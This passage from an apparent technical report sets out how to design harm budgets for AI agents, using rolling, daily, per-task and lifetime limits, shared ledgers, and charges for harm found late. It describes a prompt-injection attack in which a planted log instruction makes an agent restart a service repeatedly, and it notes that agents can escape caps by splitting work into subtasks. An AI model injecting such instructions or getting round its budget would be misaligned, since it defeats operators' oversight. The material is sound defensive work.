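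Joseph and colleagues make the loss depend on changes in the data rather than on elapsed time. Each phone sends a noisy vote on whether a statistic has changed, and the company collects new data only if enough phones vote yes. An operator can apply this idea by letting an agent open a customer's file only when something in it has changed, which uses less of a permanent budget than opening it every day.

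Many real services state their guarantee per day, week or month, but the total loss can grow well beyond the stated figure. In Ted's list, LinkedIn's report on workers' skills has a loss of 0.3 for one month of a person's data. Each monthly report covers the previous five years, so for someone whose skills don't change, the total eventually reaches 6, or 20 times the stated figure.

A sliding limit restricts only how fast an agent does permanent harm. A company may decide to accept up to 12 exposed records in any 14 days, but it should then admit that it has no limit on the total. Fading charges help only with the part of the harm that really fades. Suppose 4 of the 5 points for an exposed record fade and 1 never does. Two exposed records a day would still add up to 60 permanent points after 30 days.

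### A lifetime cap for permanent harm only

A lifetime cap can apply to permanent harm alone. The company could split its limit of 60 points into 20 for permanent harm, which never refill, and 40 for harm that ends, in a rolling 14-day window. The agent could then expose at most four records in its lifetime, and its sustained limit for wrong emails would fall from 4.3 to 2.9 points a day.

Alternatively, all charges could share the 60 points, but charges for exposed records would never expire. This leaves more room for email at first, but each exposed record permanently removes 5 points. After 12 exposed records, the agent can't do anything that carries a charge.

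A lifetime cap is the only budget that limits total permanent harm however long the agent runs. But an agent may reach it just by running for a long time. At 0.1 points a day, as in the email example, the 20-point cap lasts 200 days even if the agent makes no mistakes. The company should therefore estimate when the agent will reach the cap and schedule a review before then, so that the agent doesn't stop in the middle of its work.

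### Charging future harm at the time of the action

Radiation protection takes another approach. If a worker inhales plutonium, some of it stays in the bones and liver and irradiates them for decades. Safety staff therefore calculate the *committed dose*, which for an adult is the dose expected over the 50 years after the intake, and count all of it in the year of the intake.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many countries follow, limits workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years and to 50 in any one year. (A millisievert measures radiation dose by its likely effect on the body.) When a worker takes in radioactive material, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also counts the dose it will deliver over the next 50 years toward the year of intake, but its annual limit is 50 millisieverts, with no five-year average.

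Suppose an accident gives a worker a committed dose of 30 millisieverts, of which the body will receive 1 in the first year. If the employer counted the dose only as the body received it, the worker could take in almost as much again that year, and again the next. Counting the whole committed dose in the year of the accident leaves the worker 20 of the 50 millisieverts allowed for that year and 70 of the 100 allowed for the five-year period.

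The annual limit can safely reset because each entry already includes the future dose. Retirement also helps by limiting how much a worker can accumulate, which at 20 millisieverts a year is 900 over a 45-year career. A company, however, can run an agent and its successors indefinitely.

To copy this method, an operator multiplies points by days. A 1-point wrong email that matters for 14 days counts as 14 point-days. The harm from an exposed record has no end date, so the operator has to choose a horizon, like the 50 years used for radiation. With a ten-year horizon, a 5-point record counts as 5 × 3,650 = 18,250 point-days, as much as about 1,300 wrong emails. By Little's law, a company that wants outstanding harm to average at most 60 points can allow 60 point-days of new harm per day, or 21,900 a year. One exposed record uses five sixths of that yearly allowance.

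This makes permanent harm use up a large share of the budget while still letting the budget refill. But the amount depends heavily on the horizon the operator chooses. With a horizon of one year instead of ten, the same budget would allow 12 exposed records a year instead of one. The harm also continues past the horizon, so at one record a year, outstanding harm is 50 points after ten years and 100 after twenty.

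#### A premium for irreversible actions

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes to price agents' actions as an insurer would. Before an agent takes an action that affects the outside world, software calculates a toll equal to the action's risk minus the risk of a safe alternative fixed beforehand. If the action is sending an email, the alternative might be saving a draft.

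Chen's *irreversible-authority premium* is the extra price of permission to do something that can't be undone. Chen proves that the premium is positive when the action may cause a loss that the alternative avoids, no later step can fully make up for that loss, and the chosen risk measure reflects the difference. A positive premium doesn't always mean that the company needs larger reserves, because the new permission doesn't change the worst case if the agent is already allowed to do something worse.

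The software allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its toll fits within the remaining budget, and then subtracts the estimate. Otherwise it blocks the action, takes the safe alternative or asks a person. The budget never refills, so the total toll can't exceed the starting budget as long as the estimates are high enough.

Getting those estimates right is the hard part, and the proofs don't supply them. Chen also measures losses only up to a fixed end date, so the toll for a leak again depends on that date. Chen doesn't claim that tolls improve an agent's behaviour overall. If there is no safer way to do a job, a high toll may lead the agent to refuse it.

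### Approval outside the budget

Operators can recognise some actions that can't be undone beforehand, such as sending a file to an outsider, and Waghmare and Sufi's classes help identify them. The company can take these actions out of the budget and require a person to approve each one. That person can check the file and recipient, which an average charge doesn't reflect. The budget for ordinary mistakes can keep refilling.

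But approved harm also accumulates. If a manager approves two disclosures a day that turn out to be mistakes, outstanding harm reaches 300 points after 30 days, just as it did with the daily budget, so the approval screen should show the total so far. Managers who see dozens of requests a day will also tend to stop reading them.

Approval can't catch accidents, because an agent won't ask permission for harm it doesn't foresee. For example, it might ask to change a cloud setting without realizing that the change will expose a server's records to the public. Most companies will therefore need both approval for actions they know to be permanent and a small lifetime cap on accidental permanent harm. Deducting harm from the budget in advance works better when the harm is long but finite, such as a bad contract that binds the company for three years.

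### Who may raise the cap, and what a new agent inherits

Apple's budget shows how easily a limit can be changed. The company doubled the daily allowance for new words between two versions of macOS 10.12, and Tang and colleagues warned that it could make such changes without users' knowledge or consent. Anyone with full administrator rights on a Mac could also edit the stored balance. The researchers twice saw a balance jump for reasons they couldn't determine.

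The team whose work the cap delays shouldn't be able to raise it. It's better for someone who answers for the harm to customers, such as a data protection officer, to make that decision. The company should record the reason for any increase and the new cap where neither the agent nor its team can edit them.

Raising the cap should not erase the harm already recorded in the ledger. If the agent has used all 20 points and the company raises the cap to 30, the ledger should show 20 of 30. Clearing it to 0 of 20 would allow 20 points of new harm instead of 10 and hide the fact that four records have already been exposed.

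Replacing or retraining the agent shouldn't clear the ledger either. A radiation worker's dose record follows them from job to job because their body carries the dose. The harm from an exposed customer record falls on the customer, so the charge for it should stay with the company's customer data, whichever agent handles that data. If retraining halves the rate of errors, the company can halve the charge for future emails, but it should keep the existing charges for records that remain exposed.

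Chen's contract rules would stop an operator from erasing past exposure by splitting an action into smaller ones, opening a new session, relabelling an action or routing it through another agent. Simple designs do not prevent this by default. Access Now describes the same problem with privacy budgets. Two people who may each cause a loss of 10 can share their answers and bring the total to 20. Similarly, five agents with separate lifetime caps of 20 points could cause 100 points of permanent harm. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* mentions a shared budget for all analysts from one company as a possible variant. A company with several agents should likewise keep one ledger of permanent harm for all of them.

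A new agent could start with no budget for permanent harm because of its predecessor's mistakes, which may seem harsh. The new agent deserves a fresh assessment of its reliability, but if the company wants to give it 20 points of its own, it should raise the cap from 20 to 40. Whoever approves the change can then see how much permanent harm the company is now prepared to accept.

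## What daily and per-task resets are good for, and which longer limits they need

A rolling 14-day window and a lifetime cap can keep outstanding harm within the example company's limit of 60 points, but they are slow to stop an agent that suddenly goes wrong. If the company allows 40 points for harm that ends, an agent with a faulty template could send 40 wrong emails in one morning. A daily or per-task limit would stop it much earlier.

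### What short resets do well

A limit on each task catches an agent that keeps repeating the same action. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who plants an instruction in a log file, telling the agent to restart a service. The agent has permission to do this, so a check on each action finds nothing wrong, but repeated restarts make the service unusable. A cap of three restarts per task would stop them within minutes.

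AWS's cost guidance matches each limit to a kind of overspending. Limits per reasoning cycle catch single loops, limits per task catch too much work on one request, and limits per day catch high use that goes on for hours. AWS recommends slowing an agent down as it approaches its daily limit and abruptly stopping only individual sessions that have run out of control. This approach also makes sense for limiting harm, since heavy use in a day doesn't necessarily mean the agent is causing harm.

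A budget for each task also keeps one bad task from blocking the next. If the agent uses up its points on a muddled refund request, it can still answer the next customer. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, a normal workflow that shared a budget with one that had gone wrong completed only 48% of its work. A sub-budget of 60% of the total raised this to 89%.

Daily limits suit companies where someone reviews the agent's work every evening, because the limit then caps how much harm can build up between reviews. But the budget resets at midnight even if nobody has reviewed the work. If nobody works at weekends, the agent can use the budgets for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, a total of 30 points at 10 a day, before Monday evening's review. The company can avoid this by resetting the budget only when the reviewer signs off on the work.

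Short resets are also easy to explain and audit. An auditor can check a limit of ten points a day by adding up the charges for one date, but checking a limit that uses a half-life requires the time of every charge and a formula.

### Setting a per-task limit from past runs

RATION is security software from the AI company Perplexity and two universities. It protects agents against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

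Before a task begins, a language model sorts the user's request into a category of similar tasks and picks out any limits the user has stated, such as "at most three emails". During the task, simpler software without a language model counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes. It compares each count with the 95th percentile of past harmless runs in the same category. The counts reset to zero when the next task begins.

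When a call would take a count past its threshold, the software holds the call and prompts the agent to reread the user's request. The agent may then propose the call again. The software also raises the threshold by half, so that it doesn't keep interrupting at the same level. A threshold of 10 becomes 15, then 22.5 and, after the third interruption, about 34. The thresholds therefore don't put a firm cap on the total, but limits the user has stated do block the call.

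By definition, about one harmless run in twenty exceeds a 95th-percentile threshold. At 200 tasks a day, each of the three counts would interrupt the agent unnecessarily about ten times a day, though some interruptions would coincide. Du and colleagues suggest the 99th percentile for operators who want fewer interruptions. That would leave about two a day from each count. The choice made little difference to security, since the share of successful attacks changed by less than a percentage point when they moved the thresholds from the 80th percentile to the highest value in the past runs.

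On DTap, the hardest of four sets of simulated tasks, RATION reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5% and raised the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed from 65.7% to 69.1%. On the other three sets, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. RATION also helped when no attacker was involved. In one scenario, the user asked for a web page that didn't exist. The unprotected agent responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for instance by probing addresses that nobody had mentioned, while the agent with RATION did so in none.

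Much of the protection came from rules about single calls, such as which address the agent may write to. Du and colleagues switched on the controls one after another, and the table shows the share of attacks that succeeded at each step.

| Controls in use | DTap, telecom tasks | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| The user's rules for single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
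| Also a list of tools usual for the task | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The limits that add up actions over a task clearly helped on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks. But the thresholds from past runs also reduced the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed there, from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecom tasks, they stopped no additional attacks.

An operator can set a harm budget the same way, by recording how many points ordinary tasks use and setting the task limit at a high percentile. That limit reflects normal activity, which may be more or less than the company can tolerate. The operator has to count points as well as actions, because an agent can expose a whole customer list in one call without reaching a limit on the number of calls.

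*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a stricter budget within a single workflow. The software estimates how much harm a step could do in an unusually bad case. If that estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the software has the agent propose a different action and checks again. A step that uses up the budget exactly may go ahead, but the workflow then stops.

### Harm spread over many tasks

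Suppose an agent has to email 200 customers, and a faulty template puts the wrong price in every email. Each email counts as 1 point, and the company allows 5 points per task. If the agent sends the emails as one task, it has to stop after five. If each customer is a separate task, it sends all 200, because no task exceeds 1 point.

The definition of a task matters as much as the cap. If the agent can open subtasks that each have their own budget, it can increase its total budget by dividing up the work, even if it doesn't intend to evade the limit. Whatever a subtask uses should count against the budget of the request that started it, and only a user or the company's own software should be able to start a new request.

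Even a good defence can fail somewhere if it has enough tasks to protect. Wu and colleagues consider safety software that stops 95% of attacks in a single task and starts afresh for the next. If failures are independent, the chance that all of *N* attacked tasks go well is 0.95^*N*, so the chance of at least one failure is

**1 − 0.95^*N***

The chance of at least one failure is 49% after 13 tasks and 51% after 14. If the failure rate is one in a thousand, the chance passes 50% after 693 tasks. An agent that does 200 tasks a day reaches that number on the fourth day.

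Wu and colleagues show that the risk grows at least this fast even if failures aren't independent, as long as each new task has at least a 5% chance of failure whatever happened before. But that condition can be false in practice. In their tests of a defence that reset with every task, attacks had succeeded in 2.9% of episodes with 5 tasks and 6.2% of those with either 10 or 20. If failures had been independent, the figure for 20 tasks would have been about 11%. Perhaps all the attacks that could ever work did so early.

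Many tasks can also fail at once because they share a cause. Mohammadi examined 38,452 agent runs from two public test sets and found that when agents with different jobs encountered the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them took the same outside action. The agents needn't communicate for this to happen. If a company's agents all read the same bad template or poisoned document, hundreds of tasks may go wrong within an hour while each stays within its own limit.

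### Fifty purchasing agents and one tolerance

Mohammadi's simulation of fifty purchasing agents is such a case. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per order, with a limit on how often it orders. The company tolerates a loss of $250,000 over a trading day.

The simulation divides each window into 1,000 steps. At the ordinary rate, the fifty agents together would propose about 25 purchases in that time. The price alert then prompts about 125 more within 50 steps. The typical order is about $15,000, so nearly all of them pass the limit on a single order.

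With only the limits on each agent, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the permitted amount, or about $600,000. A shared budget kept every run within the tolerance. Mohammadi also changed the number of agents while leaving the tolerance at $250,000:

| Agents | Average loss with limits on each agent only |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance |
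| 200 | 9.7 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times |

With the shared budget, the loss stayed at about half the tolerance regardless of the number of agents. The same would apply to tasks. If a company doubles its number of tasks but keeps the same per-task limit, it doubles the harm it permits.

Splitting a purchase didn't get around the shared budget either. Agents that together tried to move $1.5 million in small orders got all of it past the individual limits, but only $459,000 past the shared budget. When Mohammadi also capped each agent at 5% of the budget, the amount that got through fell to $200,000.

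#### The size of the budget

The shared budget was equal to the tolerance. A budget half that size still covered 93% of routine purchases. Larger budgets let through more of the burst, but they became increasingly risky above one and a half times the tolerance, and at twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the limit in up to a third of runs.

A budget disrupts ordinary work mainly by making the agent wait for a refill after a burst of activity uses it up. If a daily budget runs out at 10 a.m., the agent has to stop its other work for 14 hours, whereas with a longer budget the wait could be two weeks. A daily limit can therefore protect the longer budget by keeping one morning's burst from using all of it.

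#### One long ledger instead of several resets

The attacker described earlier, who spread harmful purchases over three windows, got 72% of them past a budget that reset each time. Mohammadi tried to prevent this with a single ledger for all three windows, capped at one and a half times the tolerance with no refill in between, and reports that it was either "an outage or a no-op", meaning that it either stopped the work or had no effect.

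A ledger of 1.5 times the tolerance could both stop routine work and let an attack pass. Routine purchases typically use 85% of the budget in each window, so three windows of ordinary work need 2.55 times the tolerance. If these purchases draw on the ledger, they use it up before the end of the second window, and all work then stops. But while little has been charged to it, the ledger has more room than a single window's budget would have, so an early attack can pass.

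Given this result, a longer limit has to leave room for ordinary work over its whole length, and a shorter limit has to stop a burst from using it up. If ordinary work already needs a larger budget than the company can tolerate, no window will solve the problem, and the company has to reduce the agent's error rate or give it less to do. Mohammadi didn't test short and long windows together, so the combined design that follows is based on arithmetic.

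### Four limits that must all have room

The example company can give its agent four limits. The two longer ones come from the previous section, which divided the 60 points into 40 for harm that ends and 20 for permanent harm.

| Limit | Cap | Which charges count | When a charge stops counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 5 points | All | At the end of the task |
| Day | 10 points | All | At midnight |
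| Rolling 14 days | 40 points | Wrong emails and bad cloud settings | After 14 days for emails and 1 day for settings |
| Lifetime | 20 points | Exposed records | Never |

An action goes ahead only if it fits within what remains of every limit that applies to it. A wrong email and an exposed record both count towards the task and daily limits, but the email also counts towards the 14-day limit and the record towards the lifetime limit.

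Mohammadi gives a procedure for checking several ledgers, and it works equally well when they cover different periods:

1. The software looks up the charge in a list that the agent can't edit.
2. It checks every ledger that applies. If the charge would take any of them past its cap, it refuses the action and changes nothing.
3. If they all have room, it reserves the points in each of them.
4. It confirms the charge once the agent has acted, or cancels the reservation if the action didn't take place.

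The second and third steps have to run as one operation. Otherwise two tasks could both find the same 5 points free and both use them. The check adds almost no delay. In Mohammadi's test, reserving and confirming a charge in three ledgers took 2.6 millionths of a second, though a real system would also need time to write the charge to disk.

#### Which limit stops which harm

To simplify the arithmetic, we again assume that the company knows the full charge for each mistake when the agent makes it. The table shows the ledgers when the software refuses the next action, with the limit that caused the refusal in bold.

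| What goes wrong | Task (cap 5) | Day (cap 10) | 14 days (cap 40) | Lifetime (cap 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends wrong emails repeatedly in one task | **5** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A bad template causes one wrong email in every task | 0 | **10** | 10 | 0 |
| The agent sends four wrong emails a day, each in its own task | 0 | 0 | **40** | 0 |
| The agent exposes one record a week | 0 | 0 | 0 | **20** |

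The per-task limit ends the loop after five emails, and the company loses only the rest of that task. With the bad template, each task looks harmless, but the daily limit stops the agent after ten emails. The agent has then used only a quarter of the 14-day budget, and it can start again the next day. Someone should correct the template before it does, or it will use another quarter.

Four wrong emails a day stay well below the daily limit. The 14-day ledger fills up at the end of the tenth day, so the agent can send no more from the eleventh. On the fifteenth day, the first day's charges expire and the agent can send four more. Without the 14-day limit, outstanding harm from the emails would level off at 56 points. That is just within the company's tolerance of 60, but a single exposed record would push the total over it.

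The exposed records are the hardest to notice in the short ledgers, which show nothing unusual six days out of seven. In the fifth week, the lifetime limit stops the agent from exposing another record. With only the task and day limits, it could keep adding points at this rate, for a total of 260 a year.

Bad cloud settings are the one kind of harm here that a daily reset suits fairly well. Each counts for 3 points, so the agent can make three bad settings in a day before the daily limit stops it. All three have stopped mattering by the end of the next day.

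#### Leaving room for ordinary work

The company should also check that normal work fits within both limits. If the agent sends 100 emails a day at an average charge of 0.02 points, it uses 2 points a day and 28 in any 14 days. That leaves 8 points a day and 12 in the 14-day window for busier periods and other work. At 200 emails a day, it would need 56 points in 14 days, more than the 40 allowed, and would stop regularly even if its emails were no worse than usual, much as the purchasing agents could have used up their single long ledger.

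The longer limit should normally be smaller than the shorter ones added together. Fourteen days at 10 points each would come to 140, so the 14-day cap of 40 allows some bad days but not many in a row. The agent could hardly ever reach a cap of 140.

### Flight hours for airline pilots

US airline pilots have worked under several limits at once for decades, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised them in 2012. The current rule, eCFR's *Cumulative limitations*, limits both flight time and duty time, which also includes preparation and waiting between flights. A separate rule limits the length of a single duty period.

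| Period | Flight time | Duty time |
|---|---|---|
| One duty period, minimum crew | 8 or 9 hours | Depends on the start time and number of flights |
| 7 days | No limit | 60 hours |
| 28 days | 100 hours | 190 hours |
| 365 days | 1,000 hours | No limit |

The FAA gives its reasons in *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012). Pilots can become tired within a day or two from being awake too long, and they can also build up fatigue over many days of sleeping slightly too little. A daily limit deals only with the first problem.

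Night flights show this most clearly. The limit for a night shift is the same whether it is the pilot's first or fifth in a row. But pilots who work at night sleep less well during the day, and in the FAA's modelling their performance fell substantially after the third night. The rule therefore allows only three nights in a row, or five if the pilot gets at least two hours' rest during each shift. In a laboratory study that the FAA cites, people who had worked five nights still performed worse after 34 hours off. A rest period can therefore reset permitted hours before a person has recovered, just as a daily harm budget can reset before the harm has ended.

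The longer limits also let airlines plan for busy periods. A pilot can fly 100 hours in a peak month as long as the monthly average for the year stays at about 83. The FAA considered replacing both limits with a simpler monthly limit of 83 hours, but decided against it because airlines could then never schedule extra hours in a peak month. Similarly, a duty limit of 190 hours in 28 days averages 47.5 hours a week, but a pilot can work 60 hours in one week and fewer in another.

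Boeing and a pilots' association questioned the longest windows. Boeing argued that no scientific evidence showed a predictable effect on alertness from something that happened 28 days earlier. The association asked why flying 100 hours a month would be safe for ten months but dangerous in the eleventh and twelfth. The FAA answered that the limits gave airlines flexibility and that decades of experience had shown the existing averages to be safe. It didn't derive the 28 or 365 days from how long fatigue lasts. The flight rules are therefore a good precedent for using several limits together, but not for choosing their lengths. They also aren't a model for limiting permanent harm, since pilots recover from fatigue with enough sleep.

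#### Work already under way

A limit can be dangerous if it applies in the middle of a job. Under the flight rules reproduced in omb.report's *Flight time limitation*, pilots may exceed both the daily and the longer flight-time limits if an unforeseen problem arises after takeoff, but only as far as they need to land safely.

Agents need a similar exception. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave half the records in the old system and half in the new. Before it starts, the software should reserve enough points to cover the whole job and backing out of it. If something unexpected uses up the reserve, the agent should be allowed to exceed the limit only to reach a safe stopping point, where it should wait for a person.

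### When several limits confuse people

Airlines complained that the proposed rules had too many limits. The draft also restricted total time on duty of any kind, including office work, to 65 hours in 7 days and 200 in 28. One trade association said that the overlapping restrictions would be very hard to track. The FAA dropped the limits on total duty because the remaining ones already covered the work that makes pilots tired in flight. It kept the others and pointed out that airlines' scheduling software could easily track them.

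An operator can apply the same test to an agent's budget. Each limit should stop some pattern of harm that the others would miss or stop much later. All four limits in the example pass, but the task limit would be unnecessary for an agent that does one long task a day. A weekly limit of 30 points would add little to the daily and 14-day limits.

The company could also use fewer limits if it made the remaining ones tighter. With a calendar-day cap of about 2.6 points, harm that lasts 14 days could never exceed 40 points, so the company would not need the 14-day limit. But the agent could use only 2.6 points even on its busiest day, and it would need approval for any action charged at 3 or more. The FAA rejected a single monthly limit for much the same reason.

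If an agent's ordinary work keeps reaching its daily limit, people will stop paying attention to the limit. Alerts about failing services have a similar problem. A short window detects trouble quickly but also triggers alerts for many events that don't matter in the long run. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes an extreme case with a 10-minute window, in which staff could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the service's reliability target. After a few such days, people stop reading the alerts.

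Google's most advanced method combines several windows, but *How to alert on SLOs* suggests starting with two alerts. The first sounds when a service uses 2% of its error budget in an hour, and the second when it uses 5% in six hours. At those rates, the budget would last 50 hours and five days respectively. A company with little experience of harm budgets could likewise start with two limits that stop the agent and alerts for the others. In the example, the 14-day and lifetime limits should be the ones that stop the agent, because together they keep outstanding harm within 60 points. Task and daily alerts would tell staff when something was going wrong quickly, though at night staff might not see them in time.

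Staff don't need to watch four ledgers, because the screen can show how many points the agent can still use on its next action, which is the smallest amount left under any limit that applies. When the software refuses an action, it should show which limit blocked it and when enough points will become free. Staff who see "The daily limit has 1 point left and resets at midnight" know they can wait or approve the action, while "The lifetime limit is full" means that waiting won't help.

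## Charging harm found late and returning budget after repair

The last example applied the four limits as if the company knew the full charge for each mistake when the agent made it. In practice, a customer may report a wrong email three weeks later, or an engineer may fix a bad cloud setting within the hour. The company should update the ledger both when it discovers harm and when it confirms a repair, regardless of when the budget resets.

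### Charges that expire before anyone enters them

Suppose the agent sends a wrong email on day 0 and the customer complains on day 20. Support enters 1 point in the ledger under the date of the email. In a rolling 14-day window, charges from day 0 expired on day 14, so the new entry has no effect on the agent's budget. But the harm will last until about day 32, because in the company's earlier breakdown of a slow case, repair takes 1 day and the consequences take another 11 to end.

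| How the company enters the charge | When it counts | Harm missing from the ledger after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Under the date of the action, for 14 days | Never | 12 days |
| Under the date of discovery, for 14 days | Days 20 to 34 | None |
| Under the date of discovery, until the harm's expected end | Days 20 to 32 | None |

A single email makes little difference, but if a bad template caused 30 wrong emails on day 0, the ledger would show nothing on day 20, and the agent could add another 40 points under its 14-day cap. Outstanding harm would reach 70 points, above the company's limit of 60.

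The company should therefore start the charge on the day it discovers the harm. Keeping the charge for the full 14 days is simplest, although in this case it counts the harm for two days too long. If the customer had already found the right information by day 9, there would be no outstanding harm to charge. The company should still record the incident, because it needs the duration of the harm for its estimates.

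The software can refuse a new action that would exceed a cap, but it has to record harm that has already happened, even if the total goes over. If the company discovers five exposed records at once, the lifetime ledger should show 25 points against its cap of 20, and the agent should stop. Harm found late should count toward the 14-day and lifetime ledgers, which track outstanding harm, but not toward today's daily limit, which is meant to catch today's mistakes.

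Finding one harmful action often leads to finding others. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, recommends linking every outside effect, such as a payment, to the records that justified it. When someone finds a bad record, the company can list everything the agent did because of it. But only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back changes.

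### Legal time limits that start at discovery

Lawmakers have dealt with the same problem, because people often learn of a loss years after someone caused it. In England and Wales, a person normally has six years to sue for negligence that caused no personal injury. *Limitation Act 1980, Section 14A* (1980) allows three years from the date the person knew enough to sue, if that period ends later. Suppose a client suffers a loss from bad advice in 2010 and learns of it in 2020. The six years ended in 2016, but the client can still sue until 2023. *Limitation Act 1980, Section 14B* (1980) adds a final limit of 15 years from the negligent act, even if nobody has discovered the damage.

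The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, combines the same two kinds of limit. An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends 10 years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Some laws, however, count from the act itself. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that the one-year limit for suing debt collectors under a federal law starts with the violation, even if the victim discovers it later.

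A harm budget can use the date when the company "should have known" of a harm. If a complaint sits unread for a week, the company should have known of the mistake on the day the complaint arrived. It should therefore enter a provisional charge on that day and correct it after investigating. Otherwise, the agent would have more budget whenever the support desk was slow to read complaints.

The final time limits on lawsuits shouldn't apply to an agent's budget. They protect people from being sued over very old events, but a leaked medical record can still harm a patient after 15 years.

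### A reserve for harm that nobody has found

Even if the harm is entered when it is discovered, the ledger is too low until day 20. Insurers have a similar gap, because accidents that have already happened will lead to claims that nobody has made yet. They set money aside for these losses, which they call *incurred but not reported*.

An operator can do the same if it knows how quickly people find mistakes. Suppose they usually find 70% of the harm, measured in points, within a week. From actions taken a week ago, they have found 14 points so far. If 14 points are 70% of the total, then:

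**Expected total = 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 points**

The company should expect 20 points of harm and hold the 6 not yet found in reserve. Under the 14-day cap of 40, this leaves the agent 20 points instead of 26. If someone finds another wrong email from that week, 1 point moves from the reserve to the known harm, and the total charged stays at 20. The reserve also removes a busy team's reason not to look for mistakes, because without it every mistake they find reduces the agent's budget.

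Dividing the harm found so far by the share usually found by then is unreliable for very recent actions. If people usually find 10% of the harm by the next day, finding 1 point suggests a total of 10, and finding 2 suggests 20. In such cases, insurers start from the loss they expected in advance. Suppose the agent sent 1,000 emails at an average charge of 0.02 points, for an expected total of 20 points. With 90% of the harm still unknown on the next day, the reserve is 18 points, and with 30% unknown after a week, it is 6. If people have found only 7 points after a week, division gives a reserve of 3, while starting from the expected loss still gives 6. The higher reserve is safer because people may have found so little only because they haven't looked very hard.

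An operator who charges average harm in advance must not count it twice. The 20 points for those 1,000 emails already cover known and unknown mistakes. As people find mistakes, the software should replace part of the advance charge with the actual charges and keep the rest as the reserve. If it instead added 14 points for discovered mistakes and 6 for a reserve to the original 20, the ledger would show 40 points for 20 points of expected harm.

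#### How quickly the share can change

Data breaches show how incomplete early counts can be. Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, examined publicly reported breaches in the United States. By the end of 2022, they knew of 91 breaches from January of that year. Only 5 of these had become public in January and another 18 in February, so a count at the end of January would have included about one in twenty. Their study left out breaches that took more than a year to become public. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) mentions a 2014 breach that the hotel company Marriott reported only in 2018.

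The share of harm that people find early can also change. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, studied official notices from eight US states. The average share of breaches that organisations reported in the quarter they occurred fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. Fifteen such reports would imply 50 breaches at a 30% share and 100 at a 15% share. Once Avanzi and colleagues added the expected late reports, the number of breaches was rising, although the raw counts had suggested a decline after 2020.

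These delays include the time between discovering a breach and reporting it, so the figures themselves don't apply to agents. But an operator should recalculate its own share whenever it starts or stops regularly reviewing the agent's work, using only actions old enough for most mistakes to have been found.

#### What else belongs in the estimate

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, a textbook for insurance mathematicians, divides an estimate of unpaid claims into five parts, each of which has a counterpart in a harm budget.

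| Insurer's estimate | Counterpart in a harm budget |
|---|---|
| Known claims | Mistakes already in the ledger |
| Known claims that may cost more than expected | Mistakes that may turn out worse than their first charge |
| Claims that may reopen | Repairs that may fail |
| Claims incurred but not reported | Mistakes that nobody has found |
| Claims reported but not recorded | Complaints that nobody has entered |

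According to the textbook, several countries, including Australia and Singapore, required insurers to hold enough to cover claims at a 75% confidence level. A reserve of 6 points covers only the average. If each undiscovered mistake uses 1 point and mistakes occur independently, 6 points will be enough about 61% of the time and 8 points about 85%. A company that wants at least 75% should therefore hold 8.

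### What a delay costs during a burst

A charge entered after discovery can limit what the agent does next, but it can't undo the earlier harm. Mohammadi measured the effect of this delay with the fifty purchasing agents, whose orders surge for 50 steps after a price alert. One version replaced the budget with a *circuit breaker*, which stops all the agents once observed losses reach the $250,000 tolerance.

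| Control | Final loss, as a multiple of the tolerance | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker that observes losses immediately | 1.03 | $257,500 |
| Breaker that observes losses 50 steps late | 2.2 | $550,000 |
| Limits on each agent only | 2.4 | About $600,000 |

Even the immediate breaker slightly exceeded the tolerance because it registered each loss only after the purchase. A breaker delayed by 50 steps, the length of the burst, prevented very little. If the simulated window is a trading day of six and a half hours, 50 steps are about 20 minutes, but the example company may need two days to notice a wrong email.

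Raising charges during a burst also works only if it happens quickly. Mohammadi tested bursts in which a shared trigger made purchases harder to recover, and let the software switch to higher charges once it detected the change. Near-instant detection fixed the problem, but with a five-step delay, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, compared with 59% under the normal charges. A ten-step delay was no better than no detection.

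The speed of the burst probably explains this. About 125 purchases arrive in 50 steps, and the budget has room for only about 14% of them, so it would be full after about seven steps, before the higher charges begin.

It's safer to charge too much at first and return the excess later, but overcharging also restricts what agents can buy. With charges four times too high, the agents carried out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, measured by value. Refunds could release some of that budget. Mohammadi's design includes them but the simulation doesn't, so their effect is still unknown.

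### How much budget a repair earns back

A charge already allows for the repair that the operator expects, so the refund can't simply equal the amount recovered. It should be:

**Refund = charge − harm that remains after the repair**

Suppose a purchasing agent orders goods for $10,000 by mistake. Mohammadi's rule charges 52% of the price, or $5,200. If the company cancels the order and gets $7,500 back, it has lost $2,500, so the ledger returns $2,700 to the agent's budget. If it gets only $4,000 back, it has lost $6,000, and the ledger should charge another $800.

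By this point the software has reserved the points and confirmed the charge, as it does for every action. A repair adds two steps:

1. Someone other than the agent checks what the repair has restored and estimates the remaining harm.
2. The software returns the difference once, and links the refund to the original charge so that nobody can claim it again.

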